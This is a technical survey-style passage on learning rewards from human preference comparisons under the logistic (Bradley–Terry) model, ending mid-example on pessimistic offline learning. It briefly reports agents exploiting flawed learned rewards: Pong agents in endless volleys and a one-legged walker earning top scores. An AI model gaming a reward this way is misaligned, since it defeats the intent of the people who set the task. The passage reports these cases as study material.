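# Learning from Offline Preference Datasets in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Logistic Choice Models

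## Preferences, rewards and the logistic choice model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. Usually a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to everything the agent does, and the agent searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write down such a function. A doctor who could not put a number on a course of treatment, for example, can often still compare two courses and say which went better. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent never sees a reward and learns what to do from people's judgements of which behaviour is better.

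To learn rewards from a person's preferences, a learner must assume how the two are related. Most researchers use the logistic choice model, known in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person is more likely to pick the better of two behaviours when the difference in reward is larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this approach as prevalent but cautions that the learned reward function is a surrogate, and that researchers tacitly assume the best behaviour under the surrogate is also the best under the true reward.

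### The setting, with a small robot

The standard formal description of a task is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

In a simple example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid of squares. It starts in the bottom-left square, a charging dock is in the top-right square, and a puddle covers the centre square. The states are the squares and the actions are the four directions; a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. Every move gives a reward of −1, entering the puddle adds −5, and reaching the dock adds 10. The episode ends when the robot reaches the dock or after 20 moves, whichever comes first.

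A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a *trajectory* τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a short stretch of a trajectory is a *segment*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, $R(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$. (Many authors also discount, so that later rewards count for less. The robot does without.) Three trajectories will do most of the work below:

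- Route A goes round the edge in four moves and returns −4 + 10 = 6, the best possible.
- Route B follows the same path but bumps into a wall once, and returns 5.
- Route C cuts through the puddle in four moves and returns 1.

The agent has none of these numbers. It can only learn that someone who watched A and C preferred A. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) notes that people could also compare single actions or single states. Trajectories are the most common choice because a rater can judge them by their outcomes. However, each answer covers many steps, and the learner has to work out which step led to the preference.

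### From returns to answers

The model gives the probability that a rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(R(A)-R(B))\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

For a given β, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their returns. With β = 1, a rater chooses A over B with probability 0.73, where the gap is 1, and A over C with probability 0.993, where the gap is 5.

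The number β measures how decisive the rater is. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β goes to infinity, the probability that the rater picks the higher return goes to 1. At β = 0.2 the rater chooses A over the puddle route 73% of the time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated raters, call β the rationality constant; other authors use a temperature, 1/β. A decisive rater can still be consistently wrong about something, so Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe a rater's competence with a second number, λ, which measures how closely the rater's own scores match the true reward. A rater who is decisive but wrong in this way has a high β and a low λ.

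Ernst Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). In the original form, each player has a positive strength, and player *i* beats player *j* with probability equal to *i*'s share of their combined strength. Taking logarithms of the strengths gives the version above, with the return in place of the log-strength. The same formula follows if the rater perceives each return with an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever looks larger.

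### From answers back to returns

Learning runs the formula backwards. A *reward model* $\hat r$, often a neural network, assigns a reward to each state and action; summing along each trajectory gives predicted returns, and the logistic function turns their difference into a predicted probability. The learner then adjusts $\hat r$ to make the answers it has received as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

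$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{(A,B)}\big[\,y\log \hat P(A\succ B)+(1-y)\log \hat P(B\succ A)\,\big],$$

where *y* is 1 if the rater preferred A and 0 if the rater preferred B. Some authors record a tie as ½.

Suppose ten raters compare routes A and B, and eight choose A. Let *g* be the unknown gap, and keep β = 1. The loss is $-8\log\sigma(g)-2\log(1-\sigma(g))$. Setting its derivative to zero gives σ(*g*) = 0.8, so the fitted gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where the loss is 5.0. Assuming no difference between the routes (*g* = 0) gives a loss of 6.9. An overconfident estimate of *g* = 5 gives 10.1, because the two answers favoring B add about 5 each. With only ten answers, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.8, so the true value of 1 is within one standard error of the estimate and 0 is within two.

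If all ten raters choose A, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap between A and B grows, so no finite gap maximises it. Learners avoid this by bounding the reward or penalising large values. Raters also sometimes press the wrong button, however obvious the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random. A wrong answer at a gap of 5 then adds 2.9 to the loss instead of 5.0, so it distorts the fit less.

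### What comparisons cannot reveal

If the reward for docking rises from 10 to 100, the returns of routes A, B and C all rise by 90, because all three end at the dock. The differences between the returns stay the same, so no answer changes. The comparisons therefore determine the penalty for a move (A against B) and for the puddle (A against C), but not the reward for docking. In general, the model determines returns only up to a constant added to all of them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) removes this ambiguity by convention, requiring the reward parameters to sum to zero.

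Comparisons determine the scores up to a single additive constant only if they connect all the items. For a fixed list of items with a separate score for each, *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that the graph of comparisons be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If raters compare ground-floor routes only with each other, and upstairs routes only with each other, each floor's scores have their own free constant, and the comparisons don't determine which floor's routes are better. A reward model that assigns the same penalty to a puddle on either floor can make the two sets of routes comparable, but the result then depends on that modelling choice.

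The free constant is harmless if it shifts every return equally, because the ranking of policies stays the same. But researchers often compare segments of equal length, and then the labels also cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for each step, which can change the best policy. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every move changes it from −1 to 1. Any two four-move segments gain 8 each, so the labels do not change, but docking at once now returns 14, while wandering and docking on the twentieth move returns 30. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that the logistic model on summed rewards can fail to recover an equivalent reward in tasks like this one, where trajectories of different lengths can start from the same state.

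The second ambiguity concerns scale. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the product inside the logistic function unchanged, so the answers have the same probabilities and no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains this for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. β then has a definite value, provided the comparisons vary enough to involve every feature. Most papers instead set β = 1 and include the scale in the reward. This is usually harmless because the scale doesn't affect which policy is best. It matters when a learner pools answers from raters who differ in decisiveness, because a hesitant rater and a firm rater may have the same underlying reward even if the reward gaps inferred from their answers differ in size.

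Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when β is known and data are unlimited. If raters compare segments of every length, including single steps against an empty segment, their answers determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The empty segment has a return of zero, which fixes the constant. If raters compare only whole trajectories from the start, one more ambiguity remains, called potential shaping. For example, if the robot gets a bonus of 1 for each step towards the dock and a penalty of 1 for each step away, these add exactly 4 to the return of every route that reaches the dock, whatever its detours, so neither the comparisons nor the best policy can change.

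They also show, more surprisingly, that the rater's noise is useful. A perfectly consistent rater prefers A to B and B to C for any puddle penalty above 1. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that the edge route carries a one-in-ten risk of sliding into the puddle. An extra move that avoids this risk is worth making only if the penalty exceeds 10. The order of the three routes is not enough to determine whether it does, but the frequency with which noisy raters choose A over C is, because under the logistic model that frequency depends on the difference in reward between the two routes.

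The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the noise has exactly the logistic form. If raters watch a two-second clip and miss the puddle, they split evenly between A and C, and the fitted gap is 0 when the true one is 5. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) generalises the point by giving each pair its own degree of attention $\beta_{ij}$ and default leaning $\eta_{ij}$, so that the log-odds of an answer are $\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)+\eta_{ij}$. Then for *any* candidate rewards *v*, one can choose leanings that reproduce the observed answers perfectly. More answers of the same kind therefore cannot identify the rewards without an added restriction on attention and leanings. The logistic model also cannot fit circular preferences, such as A over B over C over A, because no set of returns can produce them. Fang and colleagues show how restrictive the model is by counting its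 free parameters. Ten items have 45 pairwise probabilities, which the model has to match with nine numbers. Knox and colleagues also report that a different rule fits people's choices better, which a later section discusses.

### Why near-certain answers teach little

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so the same error in an estimated choice probability shifts the fitted return gap more when the true gap is large. The error in the gap is roughly the error in the probability divided by the slope, σ(*x*)(1 − σ(*x*)), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and about 0.0066 at a gap of 5. For example, an estimate that is half a percentage point too high moves the fitted gap from 0 to 0.02 if the true probability is 0.5, but from 5 to about 6.4 if it is 0.993.

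Theorists summarise this in a constant that Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define as

$$\kappa=\sup_{|x|\le R_{\max}}\frac{1}{\sigma'(x)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible gap. Since $1/\sigma'(x)=e^{x}+2+e^{-x}$, κ is 4 when all gaps are near zero, about 150 when they reach 5 and about 163,000 when they reach 12. The growth is exponential. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this is worst when the agent earns reward at every step, because the range of returns then grows with the length of the episode.

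For a single pair, the number of answers needed to estimate the reward gap to a given precision grows in proportion to κ. At a gap near 0, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.2, and the same precision at a gap of 5 takes about 3,800. In the bound that Pace and colleagues prove, the reward error shrinks like κ/√N for N queries, so the number of queries needed grows with κ². Part of that difference arises because near-certain answers are also less noisy, which a worst-case bound does not take into account.

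Whether a gap in return is 5 or 6 often doesn't matter, but it does when a learner ranks two good trajectories by comparing each with a bad one. Suppose route D wanders for six moves without docking, for a return of −6. A beats D by 12 and B beats D by 11, so their probabilities of winning differ by only about one in 100,000. If A and B are compared directly, A wins with probability 73%. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the exponential growth in the number of samples needed for language-model training to such mismatched pairs. Its algorithm periodically switches to a better policy for generating the responses that others are compared against, and the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. κ therefore depends on which trajectories are compared as well as on the logistic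 model.

### Four situations under two names

Researchers use "offline" and "hybrid" for setups that differ considerably. It helps to distinguish them by whether the learner may still query a rater and whether it may still act in the environment to produce new trajectories, or *rollouts*.

| Situation | Held at the start | New questions? | New rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fixed in advance | Trajectory pairs with answers | No | No |
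| Unlabelled recordings, queries allowed | Trajectories without rewards or answers | Yes | No |
| Queries on fresh rollouts | No data | Yes | Yes |
| Old labels plus fresh queries | Trajectory pairs with answers | Yes | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of preference labels. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do too in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, but what they call the standard offline setting also includes a pool of unlabelled trajectories, and raters have compared only some segments from this pool. In Shin, Dragan and Brown's *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the learner has recordings of a robot moving between random points and can request preferences between them. It uses the answers to learn to circle a maze counter-clockwise, although no recording shows the full behaviour. Pace and colleagues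 start from the same kind of data but request preferences between trajectories simulated in a learned model of the environment instead of recorded ones. Christiano and colleagues send the rater clips of the agent's most recent behaviour. Agnihotri and colleagues start with existing comparisons and add new ones episode by episode.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits more than one row of the table because it combines offline data with online queries. It uses the offline data to narrow the set of plausible policies, and the learner then asks only about policies in that set. Query counts are hard to compare across rows, because forty answers to questions that a learner chose, about behaviour it generated, are a different resource from forty answers in an existing dataset.

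### Coverage, pessimism, optimism and regret

*Coverage* is how well a dataset represents the trajectories that a good policy would produce. A simple measure is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often that action appears there in the data. If the robot's best policy passes through the top-left corner in every episode and only one recording in fifty does, that ratio is at least 50; if no recording does, it is infinite. Comparison data need to cover the *difference* between the two trajectories in each pair. Routes A, B and C each include one docking, so the docking reward cancels whenever two of them are compared, and a thousand such comparisons give no information about what docking is worth, even though they contain two thousand dockings.

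*Pessimism* means judging each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, so a policy that relies on behaviour missing from the data scores badly. A later section shows how to compute this lowest value. *Optimism* means exploring the policy whose highest consistent value is greatest, because the agent then either does well or learns that it was wrong. Pace and colleagues combine the two, using optimism to choose what to ask and pessimism to choose the final policy.

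A learner's *regret* is the return it loses relative to the best policy, and there are two ways to count it. With $V^*$ for the expected return of the best policy and $V^{\pi_t}$ for that of the policy in episode *t*,

$$\text{cumulative regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_t}\big),\qquad \text{simple regret}=V^*-V^{\pi_{\text{final}}}.$$

Suppose one robot drives through the puddle for 20 episodes and then takes route A for the remaining 80, while another takes route B, with its one bump, in all 100. Both have a cumulative regret of 100, but the first ends with a simple regret of 0 and the second with 1. Cumulative regret is the natural measure when mistakes during learning do damage, as with patients or expensive machines. Agnihotri and colleagues use simple regret because they care about the quality of the final policy. Knox and colleagues use "regret" in an unrelated sense, for a rule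 by which people might choose between segments according to how far the actions in each fall short of the best available.

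## Querying people while the agent trains: deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

An agent that starts with no data has to produce the behaviour that people will compare. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that deep neural networks can learn this way. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from people's comparisons of short video clips. Earlier researchers had trained agents from such comparisons, but on small problems whose rewards were weighted sums of hand-coded features. Most online methods since then are variations on the 2017 method.

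### The loop

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and plays them to a rater as clips of one to two seconds. The rater picks one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the system drops the pair.
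3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the answers, using the cross-entropy loss.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the answers. Their outputs therefore tend to differ mainly where the answers do not determine the reward. Comparisons do not determine the reward's scale or additive constant, so the system normalises each network's output before averaging the three.

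The timing of the questions matters because the policy keeps changing, so later questions cover behaviour that the untrained policy never produced. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show behaviour from an untrained policy, which gives the reward model its first training data. After that, the rate of questions falls in proportion to 1/(*T* + 2,000,000), where *T* is the number of frames so far, so it halves by frame two million.

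In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal without any answer from a rater. Christiano and colleagues removed this hint by making all episodes equally long and replacing the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Equal lengths also mean that adding a constant to the reward at every step no longer changes which policy is best.

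### What the answers taught

The first tests were eight robot-control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. With 700 human answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a simulated rater who always picked the higher true return, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes learning easier. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human answers produced better results than simulated ones, apparently because the human raters had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. These comparisons are rough, since each human result comes from a single run.

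Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human answers each. With simulated raters, the agents matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 answers, but did not on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers were usually about as useful as simulated ones or slightly less useful. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the game's own score. The human raters favoured any progress towards passing another car, whereas an agent exploring at random rarely passes one and so rarely scores.

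The researchers also used the loop to teach behaviour that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, which the researchers gave themselves in less than an hour. They judged the results by eye.

An Atari run needed about five hours of rating, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Choosing better questions helps more when the rater is an expert or when only a few dozen answers can be collected.

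### Which pair to show

Ideally, the rater would compare the pair whose label would most improve the policy. Finding that pair would require predicting the policy that results from each possible label, so Christiano and colleagues used an approximation. They sampled ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each network predict the winner, and showed the rater the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If a fraction *p* of the ensemble predicts that A wins, the variance of the predictions is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all networks agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. With three networks, the only possible values are 0 and 2/9, so the variance shows whether the networks disagree about a pair but cannot rank the pairs on which they disagree.

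Votes also ignore how confident each prediction is. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, take confidence into account by choosing the question with the highest expected information gain. Suppose there are *M* equally plausible reward models, and model *m* gives A a probability $p_m$ of winning. With $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the entropy of an answer in bits, the expected gain is

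$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

The first term measures how uncertain the learner is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the learner would still be, on average, if it knew the true reward, because the rater's choice is noisy. The difference between the two is how much the learner can expect to learn about the reward from the answer.

The robot on the three-by-three grid shows why both terms matter. Route A goes round one edge of the grid, and its mirror image goes round the other. Every model that gives each move the same penalty predicts 0.5, so both terms are 1 bit. The gain is zero because the rater is equally likely to pick either route whichever model is right. Route C, by contrast, goes through the puddle. Suppose half of the models penalise the puddle and give A a 0.95 chance of being preferred to C, while the other half reward it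 and give A a 0.05 chance. The average is again 0.5, but $H(0.95)$ is 0.29, so the gain is 0.71 bits. If the rater picks A, the probability that the puddle carries a penalty rises from 50% to 95%.

| Predicted chance that A wins | Votes, *p*(1 − *p*) | Entropy of the average (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every model | no votes | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 in half, 0.49 in half | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0003 |
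| 0.95 in half, 0.05 in half | 0.25 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 in every model | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

Entropy alone rates the first three rows as equally good, and counting votes rates the second and third as equally good. Using the variance of the predicted probabilities instead of the votes solves most of this problem, because that variance is 0.0001 for the second row and about 0.20 for the third.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, a popular method that chooses questions to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible with each answer. They proved that a pair of identical trajectories maximises the volume-removal score, and found that in practice the method often produces pairs that people can barely tell apart. In their user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions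 easier in all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulated ones. The rewards in these experiments were weighted sums of a few features, which makes it easy to sample many plausible models, but such sampling is much harder when the reward is a neural network.

Information gain also depends on an accurate model of the rater's noise. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of ranking a list of items, such as school essays. An entropy rule recovered the ranking best at low to moderate noise, but a rule designed to spread the items' estimated scores apart did better at the highest noise levels.

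### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of their system one at a time, using simulated answers. Performance on some tasks improved when they picked pairs at random instead of by disagreement, so the system's success is not evidence for its query rule. They also replaced the ensemble with a single network. Disagreement cannot be measured with only one network, so this version also picked pairs at random, and the fair comparison is with the ensemble that used random queries.

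The most important ablation for offline learning collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys repeating the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only from clips of early play, so its errors went uncorrected when the improving policy reached situations those clips did not cover.

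This is early evidence that a reward model fitted to old data can fail once the policy moves away from that data, but it doesn't show that every fixed dataset fails. The clips came from a policy that had barely begun to learn, so they showed very little good play, whereas recordings of competent players would have included plenty of scored points. The agent also optimized the learned reward with no pessimism about unfamiliar situations.

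Two other ablations changed the form of the feedback. Learning a reward from single frames took many more comparisons than learning it from clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and raters took longer to judge them. Fitting the reward to exact total scores instead of comparisons worked much worse on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

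### PEBBLE and imperfect raters

The 2017 agents learned only from their latest behaviour, since older experience carried rewards from an outdated reward model. This wasted a lot of experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) makes old experience usable by recomputing the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model is updated. The agent also explores before the first question, earning a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied movements instead of random twitching.

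With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 answers, fell short of its counterpart trained on the true reward. Human raters, again the researchers themselves, taught an agent to do a backflip with 50 answers. They also corrected a simulated walker that had earned top scores while using only one leg. Choosing questions by either disagreement or entropy worked better than choosing random pairs when a four-legged robot learned to walk, but neither helped on the two simpler tasks.

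The simulated rater in these tests never made a mistake. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues also tried raters who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, or who answered according to the logistic model with β = 1. PEBBLE and the 2017 method often did poorly with these raters. Raters who skipped pairs in which neither segment was any good, or who called close pairs a tie, did not cause the same problem. On the four-legged robot, they were even more useful than a rater who always named a winner.

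### Exploring to find better questions

A learner can only ask about behaviour that it has produced, so exploration limits the questions. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, therefore let uncertainty guide the agent's actions as well as its queries. Their agent learns ensembles of three kinds of model: one predicts rewards, one predicts the next state (the dynamics), and one predicts the return beyond the end of the plan (the value). Before each action it simulates hundreds of short action sequences of *H* steps and looks for those with the highest

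$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar q$ are the average predicted reward and value, each σ is the uncertainty of one ensemble, the λs weight these uncertainties, and γ discounts later steps. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again. This is a practical form of optimism, since uncertainty raises a plan's score. When the question budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

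UBP2's query rule is also optimistic. Each reward model gives a probability that the first segment of a pair wins, and the pair's score is the mean of these probabilities plus their standard deviation. This score can differ sharply from information gain. If every model gives 0.99, the score is 0.99, although the answer would provide almost no information. If half the models give 0.95 and half give 0.05, the score is only 0.95. The highest-scoring pairs are those for which most models predict a clear win for the first segment and a minority predict a clear loss.

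Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 simulated answers. Averaged over the whole of training, which rewards fast learning, its success rate was 76.1%. The same system without any optimism reached 62.6%, and two earlier methods without a dynamics model reached 61.6% and 60.8%. Removing one part at a time shows where the gain came from:

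| Version of UBP2 | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1 |
| No bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5 |
| No bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3 |
| No bonus for dynamics uncertainty | 69.8 |
| No optimistic query rule | 69.3 |

The bonus for reward uncertainty contributed almost nothing on average, even though this is the uncertainty that the rater's answers reduce most directly. Exploring unfamiliar dynamics and the query rule both mattered much more. The query rule also beat disagreement and entropy on the harder tasks, although it doesn't consider how informative a query would be. One possible reason is that it directs questions towards promising behaviour, where errors in the reward model harm the policy most. On one of the two tasks that involved learning from images, however, methods without a dynamics model did better. Nabail and colleagues also prove a regret bound, but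 it applies to Gaussian-process models, not to the neural ensembles used in their experiments. A later section covers online methods with guarantees.

### Information gain for neural networks

Computing information gain requires many plausible reward models. Training each one separately is slow, so ensembles often have only three or five members. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead sample the models from a probability distribution. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains one network on a small set of answers and records the main directions in which its weights move. It then assumes that all plausible networks differ only along 200 such directions. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, keeps a Gaussian distribution over those 200 coordinates and updates it after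 each answer without revisiting earlier ones. The learner can then draw 100 networks from the distribution and score every candidate pair by information gain.

With 60 simulated answers on each of 12 tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. Zhou and Biyik also compared query rules across all five methods. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection for every method; disagreement and entropy each did worse for at least one.

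Better reward models did not lead to better behaviour, however. Policies trained on rewards from the active methods all performed about equally well, and either matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. None of the methods accurately predicted answers from a crowd of human raters, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the raters that a single Gaussian cannot represent. The candidate pairs in these experiments came from recorded trajectories, so the results concern the choice of questions and not the agent's exploration. A later section covers query selection from recordings in detail.

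### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A learner often has some knowledge of the task before its first query. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), for example, combines demonstrations with preference queries. But a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug level and ignore how close it passes to a bystander. The robot may then wrongly infer that the distance doesn't matter, and its first questions go towards correcting that mistake. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) avoids this by first sorting the task's features into three groups. The starting distribution over rewards keeps what the demonstrations taught about well-demonstrated features, treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and puts the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Most of the uncertainty is then about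 the neglected features, so ordinary information gain picks questions about them without any special rule.

In two simulated robot-arm tasks, this starting point improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with starting from the demonstrations alone. The largest gain was 30.8%, in one configuration after four questions. If the sorting step wrongly marks a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the robot discards good information and starts out worse.

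Merker and colleagues also had the robot explain each question, telling the rater which neglected feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, the better starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study did not test the effect of sorting mistakes. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped for the first few questions and then made the learned reward worse. Answers about a single feature can show that a person wants the mug kept away from bystanders, but not how much tilt they would accept to get that distance.

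## Pessimistic maximum likelihood on a fixed set of labelled comparisons

When nobody can answer further questions, a learner has to choose a policy using only the comparisons it already has. For example, a hospital may hold thousands of judgements about past courses of treatment but be unable to try new ones just to collect data. A policy may then look good only because a few answers favour it by chance, and no later answers will correct the mistake. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by its worst plausible value. The methods in this section all fit a reward model first, and the next section covers methods that skip that step.

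### Three treatments

Suppose doctors preferred treatment A to B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and treatment C to B in three of only four. With β = 1, the fitted gaps are ln(600/400) = 0.41 for A over B and ln 3 = 1.10 for C over B. The standard error of a gap fitted to *N* comparisons is about $1/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, where *p* is the share of wins.

| Treatment | Wins against B | Fitted gap | Standard error | Gap minus two standard errors |
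|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 of 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| B | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | −1.21 |

A greedy learner, which acts on its best estimates regardless of their uncertainty, picks C, while one that uses the lower bounds in the last column picks A.

With only three treatments, the greedy choice is defensible. If all gaps seemed equally plausible beforehand, C is better than A with a probability of roughly 70%. Pessimism matters more when there are many candidates, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be one of the noisiest. Suppose the records also contain 20 treatments that are exactly as good as B, each with four comparisons. The chance that at least one of them wins three or more is 99.9%, and the greedy learner then chooses it over A and gives up a well-supported advantage.

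### The confidence ellipsoid

Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. They start with one-step decisions, such as choosing a treatment for a patient, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. The vector $\phi(s,a)$ contains $d$ features of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the learner estimates the $d$ weights in $\theta$.

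1. The learner fits the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood under the logistic model.
2. It measures how much the data reveal about each combination of features. If $x_i$ is the difference between the features of the two options in pair *i*, the measure is the matrix $\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$.
3. It keeps every θ close enough to $\hat\theta$, where closeness takes account of how much data there is in each direction:

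$$\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)}\;\le\;\rho,\qquad \rho= c\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

4. It chooses the policy whose worst value over all these θ is highest.

The set in step 3 is an ellipsoid, short in directions that the data cover well and long in the others. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The number *c* is fixed, and κ is the curvature constant, which is large when some comparisons are nearly certain. In the example, the ellipsoid is about 16 times as long in C's direction as in A's, because A has 250 times as many comparisons as C and √250 ≈ 16.

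The worst value in step 4 has a simple formula. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the actions that policy π takes, and let *v* be the features of a reference option. Then

$$\min_\theta\,\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-\rho\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

The first term is the estimated advantage over the reference, and the second is a penalty for features that the comparisons rarely varied. (If the comparisons never varied some feature, a small extra term keeps Σ invertible.)

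Subtracting a reference is necessary because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward. If every recorded route of the small robot ends at the dock, the docking reward is unknown, so every route has an extremely low worst-case value when no reference is subtracted. Subtracting the value of another route that docks cancels the unknown reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

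If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the chosen policy's true value is at least its worst value. The learner picks the policy with the highest worst value, so the chosen policy's worst value is at least the best policy's. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the best policy's true value and its worst value, which is no more than twice the best policy's penalty. This bound does not depend on uncertainty about the other policies. If A is the best treatment, the two-standard-error learner loses at most about 0.26, however many poorly tested treatments the records contain. If C is the best, the bound rises to 4.6, so the guarantee is weak when the data barely cover the best policy.

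Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For a given level of coverage, every learner loses at least an amount proportional to √(*d*/*N*) on some problem, which matches the pessimistic learner's worst-case loss apart from constants.

### Where plain maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem to show that the greedy version can fail. It has four actions and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

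| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | *N* − 1 with action 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | *N* − 1 with action 1, one with action 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one with action 2 |
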